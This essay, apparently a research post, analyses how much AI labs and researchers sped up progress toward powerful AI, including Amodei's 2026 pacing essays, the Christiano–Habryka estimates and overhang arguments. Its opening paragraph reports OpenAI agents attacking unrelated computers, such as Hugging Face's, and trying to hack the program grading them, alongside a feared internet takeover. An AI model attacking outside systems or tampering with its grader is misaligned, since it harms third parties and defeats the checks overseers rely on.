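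His second reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He added that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

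Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

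Amodei admitted that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic was taking part, but in giving his reasons he treated the speed as an industry-wide problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he was struck that the argument came from the head of a company that was winning the race it warned about and preparing to sell shares to the public.

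Amodei also explained why he had not supported slowing down in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause. In his view, researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time because they were too weak, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thought an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

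This is hard to reconcile with his defense of holding Claude back. If extra time was worth so little in 2023, the few months gained in 2022 can't have been worth much either. The two views are consistent only if the main benefit of holding Claude back in 2022 was to delay a race that would otherwise have left the world less time later, when models were worth studying.

If Amodei is right that time with today's models is much more valuable to researchers than time with weaker ones, what Anthropic has done since 2023 may matter more than what its founders did at OpenAI. If GPT-3 made every later model arrive a year sooner but left the gaps between them unchanged, researchers lost a year in which they had only weak models to study. If competition shortens the gaps between today's models, they lose some of the more valuable time.

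In the second essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei conceded that being ahead speeds up the field. He weighed this against the greater influence of a leading company, but added in a footnote that a company can still draw competitors toward safer practices to some extent without being in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) took up this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic leads others into racing toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic could have much of the same influence from second place.

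Amodei believed the company's record justified the strategy as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He said the aim was to make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist. To support the claim that Anthropic has done this, he would need an estimate of how much it has sped up AI, which he did not give where he made the claim.

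Outside evaluators may not supply it either. In the September essay, Amodei gives them the job of checking safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess whether models are aligned. He had a good reason for wanting them, which Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Even when Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic also makes that choice when it describes its effect on the race, but the job Amodei described for evaluators does not include checking that description.

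### What a six-week delay is worth

In the second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident forced the delay, and Amodei was willing to extend it.

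He also announced an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei suggested that a law should start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reported a model estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thought was slightly too low. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where he works. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

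Amodei was describing what Anthropic might lose to its competitors, while Lifland was estimating how much extra time the world would have before AI became dangerous. Lifland's estimate of two or three days is close to Christiano's guess that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI a "few days" closer. Both figures are very rough, but if they are about right, a costly delay by a leading company in 2026 would roughly offset the speed-up from one influential researcher's work between 2017 and 2020.

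Lifland was more impressed by the waiting period. He expected that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He expected a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He stressed that these were midpoints of very wide ranges, and he still wanted a much longer slowdown.

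Some readers doubted that the six-week delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic had released new models earlier in November. Another commenter replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a lot to give up for a pretense.

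### How far ahead is Anthropic?

Outside measurements show where Anthropic stood when Amodei wrote the second essay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch, the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A lead of five points was therefore worth

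5 / 14 ≈ 0.36 years

or a little over four months of progress at the usual rate.

The lead lasted much less than four months. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and on November 17 Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Anthropic was clearly no longer waiting for others to go first, whatever Amodei told people in 2022. But the tie also supports his claim that competitors are close behind. OpenAI can't have built such a model in eight days, so it must have finished most of the work before Fable 5.2 came out. If Anthropic had canceled that one release, the public would have waited about a week longer for an equally capable model.

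We can't conclude that Anthropic as a whole has brought AI forward by only a week, because taking away the company would change much more than taking away one release. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have spent less, released its models later or tested them for longer. The two companies' releases could be close together because they happened to be moving at the same speed, or because each was pushing the other to go faster.

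The trend of 14 points a year can't show whether Anthropic sped up the race, because Anthropic's own models and the competition they created helped produce that trend. We have no trend for a world without Anthropic to compare it with. We also learn little from the index about models that companies use internally before releasing them, which matter most for the feedback loop that worries Amodei. Better evidence would have to come from inside Anthropic's competitors, such as whether OpenAI ever enlarged a training run or launched a model earlier because of something Anthropic did.

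## By how much did this work bring powerful AI closer?

Published estimates range from a few days to five years or more. Most are guesses from online discussions, and hardly anyone has shown how they got their number. The most useful attempt is an exchange between Christiano and Habryka in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. They started far apart, but by the end their estimates of the effect of releasing ChatGPT differed by only a factor of about five.

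To estimate how much something sped up AI, someone has to pick a cause, such as ChatGPT, and an endpoint, such as powerful AI. They then work out how much the cause added to the money, labor or ideas going into AI, beyond what would have come anyway, and convert that addition into time. The conversion gets the least attention, although the same extra money can bring the endpoint forward by almost a month or by less than a day, depending on how long the increase lasts.

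### The $10 billion argument

Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought this was far too high, because people would have noticed how good language models had become eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it better to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

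Christiano also thought the total would be far too large if credit were assigned Habryka's way. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions about language models, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer (the network design behind GPT) also affected AI investment. He wrote that such causes must add up to 100% of the variance in that investment, "not 100000%".

He asked Habryka for numbers. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organizations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could easily vary by 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that half, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product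 in years.

Christiano replied that he hadn't realized how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. He was "probably happy to agree" that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total of $200–500 billion, a rise of 2–5%. He guessed that such a rise could bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought ChatGPT had sped AI up in other ways too, and estimated that the release as a whole had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks.

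Habryka's own estimate was 8–16 weeks. He expected much of the $10 billion to go into attempts to build powerful AI, whereas a lot of other AI spending goes into applications. He therefore thought each of these dollars would shorten timelines three to five times as much as the average dollar of AI spending. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and he expected some of the new investment to attract more.

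A few days later, Habryka read that ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and he raised his estimate of its impact by 50%. That would increase his earlier figure in weeks to 12–24 weeks, but he did not give a new figure himself.

The total of $200–500 billion is open to doubt. Another commenter calculated that a large technology company investing $50 billion in AI in one year would have to hire about 55,000 people, when such companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees altogether. The commenter thought $50 billion was more likely for the major companies combined. If so, and if Habryka was right about start-ups, the total was about $150 billion, and the extra $10 billion was nearly 7% of it. But someone else pointed out that $200–500 billion would be much easier to justify if it included spending on AI chips.

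### From money to weeks

Neither man showed how he converted money into time. The following model is only an illustration, but it helps to explain their numbers.

Suppose that the effort going into AI grows exponentially, and that powerful AI arrives once the total effort ever spent on it reaches a fixed amount. If effort grows at a rate g and something permanently raises it by a fraction x, powerful AI arrives sooner by

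ln(1 + x) / g years

If effort doubles every year, g is ln(2), or about 0.69. A permanent 2% rise in effort then saves about 10 days, and a 5% rise saves about 26. At this rate, effort takes about 26 days to grow by 5%, so a world with 5% more effort is always that far ahead.

A temporary rise saves much less time. If effort doubles every year, starting with 1 unit in the first year, the next four years bring 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. Raising effort by 5% in the first year alone adds 0.05 units. By the end of the fifth year, effort runs at about 22 units a year, and 0.05 units takes only about 20 hours. So if powerful AI is five years away, a 5% rise that lasts one year brings it less than a day closer.

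The gap between 26 days and 20 hours comes from different assumptions about what happens after the first year. If investment grows because chips get cheaper or the economy grows, one good year for AI soon stops mattering. But if successful products fund the next round of investment, a good year raises investment in every later year too, and the effect is closer to the permanent case. Christiano said his estimate depended partly on this, as well as on how fast investment was growing and how quickly returns diminished.

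He also mentioned the importance of skilled people, which may be why his one to two weeks is shorter than the 10 to 26 days in the model. Money buys computing power more easily than it buys good researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from another analyst, Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

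where compute means research compute only. With 5% more compute and no more researchers, progress speeds up by only 2.2%. The saving falls from 26 days to about 12, and for a 2% rise it falls from 10 days to about 5. That is close to Christiano's range.

Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release is harder to reconcile with his view that GPT-4 would soon have had the same effect. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had raised effort by 5% only until then, it would have saved a few hours in this model, so he must have expected some of the effect to last.

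The model can also easily reproduce Habryka's range. If each extra dollar counts three to five times as much as an average one, a 2–5% rise in spending has the same effect as a 6–25% rise, and the model gives about 4 to 17 weeks. His assumption about where the money would go is therefore enough to explain most of the disagreement. He admitted that it was a guess with huge uncertainty.

His worry about a race could explain the rest, since a race might increase both the level of effort and its growth rate. If competition cut the doubling time of effort from twelve months to eleven, powerful AI that had been five years away would arrive about 16 weeks sooner, four times the speedup from a permanent 5% rise in effort.

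Habryka was also giving an average over possible outcomes. If there were a 90% chance that ChatGPT saved 4 weeks and a 10% chance that it saved a year, the average would be almost 9 weeks, even though 4 weeks is much more likely. Two people could agree about the likely case and still report very different numbers because one takes the unlikely case more seriously.

### What a better method is worth

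RLHF and the scaling laws were ideas, and ideas can speed AI up without extra money by getting more out of the same computing power. To estimate how much time such a gain saves, we need to know how much capability improves with extra compute and how fast it is rising anyway.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated both. It combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. To estimate the effect of compute, it used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, models of several sizes were trained with the same method. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute.

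An idea that makes training m times as efficient is worth as much as m times the compute. If nobody else would have found it, it saves about

0.168 × ln(m) / 0.55 years

Doubling efficiency therefore saves about 77 days, a 10% improvement saves 11 days, and a 3% improvement saves a little over three days. Christiano's guess that his own work saved a "few days" is roughly equivalent to a permanent 3% gain in efficiency.

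The figures are rough, with the doubling time ranging from 55 to 92 days depending on which Llama family is used. Ho and colleagues were much less certain about how fast algorithms improve overall. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, but their range ran from 1 (no progress) to 50. For the most efficient models of their time, they estimated a factor of nine.

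Newer evidence suggests that better methods now matter even more. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, his co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that better algorithms accounted for a large part of AI's recent gains. More efficient training had let models become more capable with the same compute or less.

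Progress may also have become faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that independent evaluators found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

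If the whole field were improving twice as fast, doubling efficiency would save only about 38 days, because others would make up for a missing idea sooner. The same contribution therefore saves less time in a fast-moving field. But each day may be worth more to safety researchers if, as Amodei argues, they learn more from today's models.

The formula is hard to apply to the work of 2017 to 2020 for two reasons. One is that an idea can help large models much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a new network design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one a hundred thousand times larger. By the formula, the design saves 11 days if we judge it by the small run and about five months if we judge it by the large one. Ho and colleagues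 assumed that gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test it. Small experiments from 2019 could therefore be a poor guide to how much an idea helps today.

The other complication is replaceability. Suppose somebody else would have found the same idea two years later, but still well before powerful AI. Developers would then have had it in time for the final system either way. Finding it early speeds up progress only by saving others the work of finding it and by letting people build on it sooner. That effect could be large if the idea attracts investment, or almost nothing.

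The formula also leaves out much of the effect of RLHF and the scaling laws, which attracted customers and gave companies a reason to spend far more on training. The model of money and effort suits those effects better.

### Why the parts can add up to more than the whole

Counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to the total, so Christiano's complaint about 100,000% of the variance is weaker than it sounds. For example, if a successful company has two founders and neither would have started it without the other, each founder's counterfactual impact is the whole company. Their impacts then add up to twice the total.

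A commenter in the discussion gave the example that perhaps Google would not have invested heavily in AI if OpenAI had never shown that RLHF worked, or if Google had had different leaders. In that case, both OpenAI's researchers and Google's leaders can truthfully say that the investment depended on them.

The error can also go the other way. If two companies are both about to release the same product, removing either one changes almost nothing, so each can say it made no difference. But removing both would mean no product. Amodei writes that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" if one company did not. Every leading company could say the same, and all of them could be right, even if together they have a large effect on the date.

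Habryka got some support on the mathematics later in the exchange. The shares of variance that independent causes explain do have to add up to 100%, but the sizes of their effects don't. If investment typically differs from its expected level by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion. The variance is the square of the typical difference, and

100 × 10² = 100²

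The hundred effects would add up to $1,000 billion if they were all in the same direction, but in practice many would cancel out. The existence of many other causes therefore doesn't make an effect of $10 billion for ChatGPT absurd. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the mathematics "a bit wrong", though he thought he had been allowing for this intuitively.

The same problem came up in November 2026 in estimates of what had made Anthropic faster. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Tadepalli argued that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company also has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once he counted the extra compute separately, AI's share fell below 50%.

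The formula Tadepalli used shows why there is no single right answer. Suppose a company doubles both its research labor and its compute, so that progress doubles from 1 to 2. Progress would have been 1.37 without the extra labor and 1.46 without the extra compute. Labor therefore made a difference of 0.63 and compute a difference of 0.54, which add up to 1.17, more than the actual gain of 1. If the company bought the compute only because its researchers had become more productive, we could reasonably credit the whole gain to labor.

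Economists often deal with this by averaging each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. With the two founders, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds the whole company, so each gets half the credit. This divides credit fairly, but it doesn't show a researcher who is deciding whether to take a job what will happen if they say no.

So we can't test Christiano's estimate by adding up the effects of everyone who worked on AI, or find the effect of safety researchers as a group by adding up their individual effects. To find a group's effect, we would have to imagine removing all its members at once. That gives a much larger number than adding up individual effects, because the members who would have replaced one another are gone too.

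### The estimates in years

People who estimate the effect of a whole company or community usually give answers in years. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of Anthropic who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. He thought that Dario Amodei and his colleagues had removed most of the obstacles to such a product, and that no other company was ready to train language models at the same scale.

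In 2023, a LessWrong commenter had similarly estimated that the world would have taken another three to seven years to develop something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-2 and invested in RLHF. The commenter called this "just my eyeballing" and asked for better-informed estimates.

Another participant in the same discussion thought Google and others were probably only about six months from releasing their own products. These estimates differ partly in how much of OpenAI's work they leave out. If only ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been missing, Google would still have had GPT-3 and OpenAI's papers to learn from. By then it had also trained PaLM, a very strong language model, but had not turned it into a product. Six months is plausible in that case. Removing OpenAI's earlier work as well could easily add years, but PaLM is weaker evidence about that case because Google trained it after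 seeing GPT-3.

A ChatGPT-like product is also much less capable than powerful AI would be. The commenter who guessed three to seven years explained the difference with two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In one, powerful AI arrives as soon as computing power becomes cheap enough, so OpenAI could bring chatbots forward by years without changing the date of powerful AI. In the other, computing power doesn't matter and progress depends on a series of discoveries, so making one of them early brings powerful AI closer. The commenter thought the real world was more like the second.

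Kaplan's remark that algorithms have dominated recent progress seems to support this. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. The pace of discovery may therefore depend on the supply of chips, and making one discovery a few years early might bring powerful AI forward by much less than that.

In another discussion in 2023, people debated how much the communities concerned about AI risk had sped up AI by helping to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One participant argued that even if these communities had made serious work on powerful AI start ten years earlier, powerful AI would have arrived less than four years later without them. The participant reasoned that chips for video games would have kept improving anyway, and that once someone tried training large models, they could have moved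 through the early stages very quickly. Another participant put the speed-up at around five years. A third gave a 3% chance that it was more than ten years, while a fourth had assumed that people were talking about 10 to 40.

In the model of effort, if effort doubles every year, bringing powerful AI forward by three years means raising the world's effort to eight times what it would otherwise have been and keeping it that much higher. It is hard to believe that one chatbot release did this. It is more plausible for the early development of large language models, because so few people were working on them in 2019 that one group could have been a large part of the total. But the increase would still have to last, and other companies put much more effort into these models after ChatGPT.

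The following table puts the estimates side by side, including some from earlier in this history:

| Who made the estimate | Cause | What it moved | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days sooner |
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in AI investment | Powerful AI | 1–2 weeks sooner; under a week if the rise lasts one year |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 1–4 weeks sooner |
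| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 8–16 weeks sooner |
| Lifland | Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days later |
| Amodei | Holding back Claude in 2022 | The race between companies | A few months later |
| A LessWrong commenter, 2023 | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Comparable public products | About 6 months sooner |
| Ellen | OpenAI's existence | A ChatGPT-like product | At least a few years sooner |
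| A LessWrong commenter, 2023 | OpenAI's work on GPT-3 and RLHF | ChatGPT-like abilities | 3–7 years sooner |
| A LessWrong commenter, 2023 | Communities concerned about AI risk | Powerful AI | Less than 4 years sooner |
| A LessWrong commenter, 2023 | Communities concerned about AI risk | Powerful AI | About 5 years sooner |

The estimates range from a few days to a few years, a difference of several hundred times, but the people who gave them were mostly answering different questions. Christiano estimated that one person's work brought powerful AI a few days closer, while Ellen estimated that a whole company's work brought the arrival of a chatbot forward by a few years. Someone could believe both. Only Christiano and Habryka gave estimates for the same narrow cause and the same endpoint, and the midpoints of their ranges are 2.5 and 12 weeks.

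There is also a real disagreement about how much history depends on individual decisions. Christiano wrote that he and Habryka had a lasting difference here, because he thinks fundamentals matter more and Habryka thinks events are "more contingent and random". On Christiano's view, cheaper chips and commercial interest would produce much the same technology at much the same time, whoever is involved, whereas on Habryka's, a few unusual people can change the date a lot. The estimates can't be used to settle this, because each person relied on their view of history to produce them.

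For RLHF alone, a speed-up of weeks seems more believable than one of years. If we accept Habryka's claim that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, his figures imply at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's would imply one-half to two weeks, though he doubts that RLHF accounted for that much. Neither estimate includes any speed-up from companies' later use of reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming. The early scaling of language models could plausibly have made chatbots arrive years sooner. How much closer it brought powerful AI is much less clear, and nobody has published a careful estimate.

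### Why the number of competitors may matter more

After trading estimates in weeks, Christiano and Habryka both suggested that another effect might matter more. Christiano guessed that this was "probably more people entering the space". Habryka said that, apart from shorter timelines, he was most worried about the number of companies. He thought regulation would be much harder with both Google and Microsoft fully committed to AI. He also considered them less careful than the leading labs of the time, which had a lot of independence, though he stressed that this was not much of a compliment to the labs.

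Extra competitors could matter more than speeding up the technology by a few weeks. Suppose the leading companies could gain a year for safety work by agreeing to slow down, but only if all of them agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. With three companies, the chance of an agreement is 51%. With six, it is 26%. The three extra companies therefore reduce the expected time gained for safety work by a quarter of a year, or 13 weeks, even if they don't speed up the technology at all. That is more than three times Christiano's highest estimate for ChatGPT.

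These numbers are invented, and real companies would not decide independently. If one large company agreed, others might follow. A government could also impose a slowdown without asking each company. But more competitors make it less useful for any one of them to slow down alone. By Ho and colleagues' measure, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

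Another commenter disagreed with Habryka about regulation, arguing that large companies often support expensive rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Examples included taxi companies lobbying against ride-sharing start-ups and car makers lobbying for strict standards for self-driving cars. Google and Microsoft might accept rules that slowed AI down if the rules also protected their position. A sudden series of breakthroughs could also alarm the public into demanding regulation.

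A chatbot could make an agreement easier if it alarmed the public a year early, or harder if it quietly attracted three new competitors. Both effects seem possible, and neither depends in any simple way on when powerful AI arrives.

It is also easier to tell who created a new competitor than who made powerful AI arrive sooner. Google was already a major AI developer before ChatGPT, and might have released its own chatbot within months even without it. But Anthropic would almost certainly not exist without the people who left OpenAI to found it. One commenter thought Anthropic's presence put some pressure on OpenAI to release products with less care, and sped AI up "at least a little". Another suggested that a successful new company also encourages others by showing investors that newcomers can compete.

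## Do the justifications hold up?

People who helped advance AI, or who now work at the leading companies, mostly defend themselves with five arguments. They say that someone else would have done the same work, that slowing down now only makes progress faster later, and that safety research needs the most capable models. They also say that a careful company can influence its rivals to adopt safer practices, and that careless people will build AI if careful people stay out.

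In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith weighs most of these arguments from both sides. Carlsmith had studied AI risk for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation, and was leaving to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but was "less sure than I'd like to be". He put the chance that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and did not think medical or economic benefits could justify that risk at present. He thought the only viable reason to try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was that someone else might build it instead.

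### Someone else would have done it

The argument has two premises: other people would soon have done the same work, and nobody is to blame for bringing about what was going to happen anyway. It follows that the work did little harm.

If others would soon have done the same work, its benefits would soon have arrived anyway, just as its harms would, so replaceability can make a net loss smaller but can't turn it into a gain. Suppose that having a new method a year early does 3 units of good and 5 units of harm. Someone who develops it a year before anyone else causes a net loss of 2 units. If others were only a month behind, the net loss is a twelfth of that, or about 0.17 units.

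In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka recalled that people working on RLHF used to tell him it might well not happen without them. Someone who claims credit for RLHF's benefits on those grounds can't also excuse its harms by saying it would have happened anyway.

Paul Christiano replied that it matters to do things sooner and differently. The argument for doing them sooner is weak, because an earlier start also brings the harm forward, and because most of the methods meant to follow RLHF did not work until models were much larger. The argument for doing them differently is better. Christiano thought it was good to push developers toward something cleaner and more flexible than the hacks they might otherwise have used, some of which would have given them no way to adjust the reward. If the first good method becomes the standard, that benefit can last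 long after others would have caught up. But early work can also do lasting harm, for example by creating a new competitor.

The claim that others were close behind is a factual one, and it may be true of scaling up language models but not of releasing them, or the reverse.

Several groups outside OpenAI were interested in scaling before 2020. In 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*). Using the equivalent of about 50 years of computing on a single graphics chip, they found power laws in all four areas. The exponents on real problems mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times as much data usually cut the error by 15% to 55%. They suggested using such curves to predict what it would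 take to beat the best existing systems. In 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* examined how model size and data size together affect error, for text and images.

This interest was not completely independent of the people in this history. Hestness and colleagues cited, among other earlier evidence, a 2016 speech-recognition study led by Dario Amodei, who had worked at Baidu. They also mainly studied the effect of more data, and did not go on to build a giant language model.

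The sizes of the leading models suggest that other companies were moving in the same direction, but in smaller steps:

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8.3 billion |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 billion |
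| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280 billion |

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen argued that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build GPT-3, but had not done so because they did not believe in scaling as Amodei and his colleagues did. GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system DeepMind had already built. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Branwen noted that no comparable model had since exceeded even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters.

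But outsiders could not see all the work going on inside the labs. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021, but DeepMind had put together the model's training text by November 2020, within weeks of Branwen's remark. DeepMind had either reacted quickly to GPT-3 or already been preparing. The paper cites GPT-3 as the model that realized the predicted gains from scale, and its last listed author is Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI. So Gopher is good evidence that DeepMind could build such a model, but weaker evidence that it would have done so without OpenAI's example.

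Branwen quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener on why an example matters so much. Wiener thought the one secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. GPT-3 likewise showed that such a model could be built.

Google was even more reluctant to release language models than to scale them. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023) describes a chatbot called Meena, which the engineer Daniel De Freitas and his colleagues had built by 2020. They wanted to release it at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Executives refused, saying it did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas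 tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. In 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as Pluto and as a paper airplane, but the public still could not use it.

Even after ChatGPT succeeded, Pichai told employees that Google had to move "conservatively" because of the risk to its reputation, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out.

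Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) admitted in a Stanford talk, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, that the company had "messed up". He said it had invested too little in scaling after inventing the transformer, and had been "too scared" to offer people chatbots because "chatbots say dumb things".

This is strong evidence that Google would not have released a chatbot in 2022 without OpenAI. But Google was not the only company that could have taken OpenAI's place. A cautious company can't hold a technology back for long if its engineers can leave and build it elsewhere. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in frustration in late 2021, and their new company, Character, released chatbots in 2022.

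Someone else would very likely have scaled up language models and released a popular chatbot. But the defense depends on them doing so nearly as fast, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Slowing down builds an overhang

An overhang is unused room for fast progress, such as idle computing power or abilities nobody has noticed, that builds up while developers hold back. If they later use it all at once, the world loses most of the time it seemed to gain and has to adapt to more sudden changes. On this view, steady progress is safer than a delay followed by a rush.

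Christiano applied this argument to scaling as well as to RLHF. He wrote that it would be "significantly better" if the training run that first produces transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If a run costs $1 billion, many organizations can afford one, and those with more money can quickly pay for one ten times larger. A $10 billion run leaves less room for a sudden jump.

The same computation gets cheaper every year. If costs keep falling as fast as Jack Clark's figures for GPT-2 imply, a run that costs $10 billion will cost $1 billion a little over two years later. The drawback of Christiano's safer world is therefore that transformative AI arrives about two years earlier, unless the two worlds differ in some other way.

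For the argument to work, three conditions have to hold:

1. Chips, money or ideas go on accumulating during the slowdown.
2. Developers can use them quickly once it ends.
3. The time lost in the later rush is worth more than the time gained earlier.

The first two justifications were at least partly true around 2020. By Branwen's account, large companies already had enough computing power for GPT-3 and lacked only the conviction to use it. Google had also held back its chatbot technology for years, then announced Bard within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But the rush to release chatbots in early 2023 did not cancel out the more than two years that had passed without one.

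The first condition is less likely to hold if companies buy chips because AI is succeeding. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suspected that cryptocurrency had been the main use for graphics chips for several years, and that the expected growth now came from AI. During an AI slowdown, people would still buy chips for cryptocurrency and video games, but AI companies would buy far fewer.

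How much this matters is easy to see in a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose the compute available for the largest training runs normally grows fourfold each year, but would grow only 1.4-fold if AI stood still. After a three-year pause, developers have 1.4³, or about 2.7, times as much compute as when they stopped. They can use it immediately, which saves them the time that 2.7-fold growth normally takes:

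ln(2.7) / ln(4) ≈ 0.7 years

The pause still delays AI by about 2.3 years, and the overhang cancels only a quarter of the time gained. If compute grew threefold a year even during the pause, the overhang would cancel almost 80% of it.

Christiano expected the losses to cancel "most of the benefits" of slowing down. That is reasonable if computing power grows mainly for reasons unrelated to AI's success, but harder to believe if companies built the chips and data centers because of models like GPT-3. In that case, the early work on scaling used up a small overhang of idle hardware and created demand for far more hardware than it had used.

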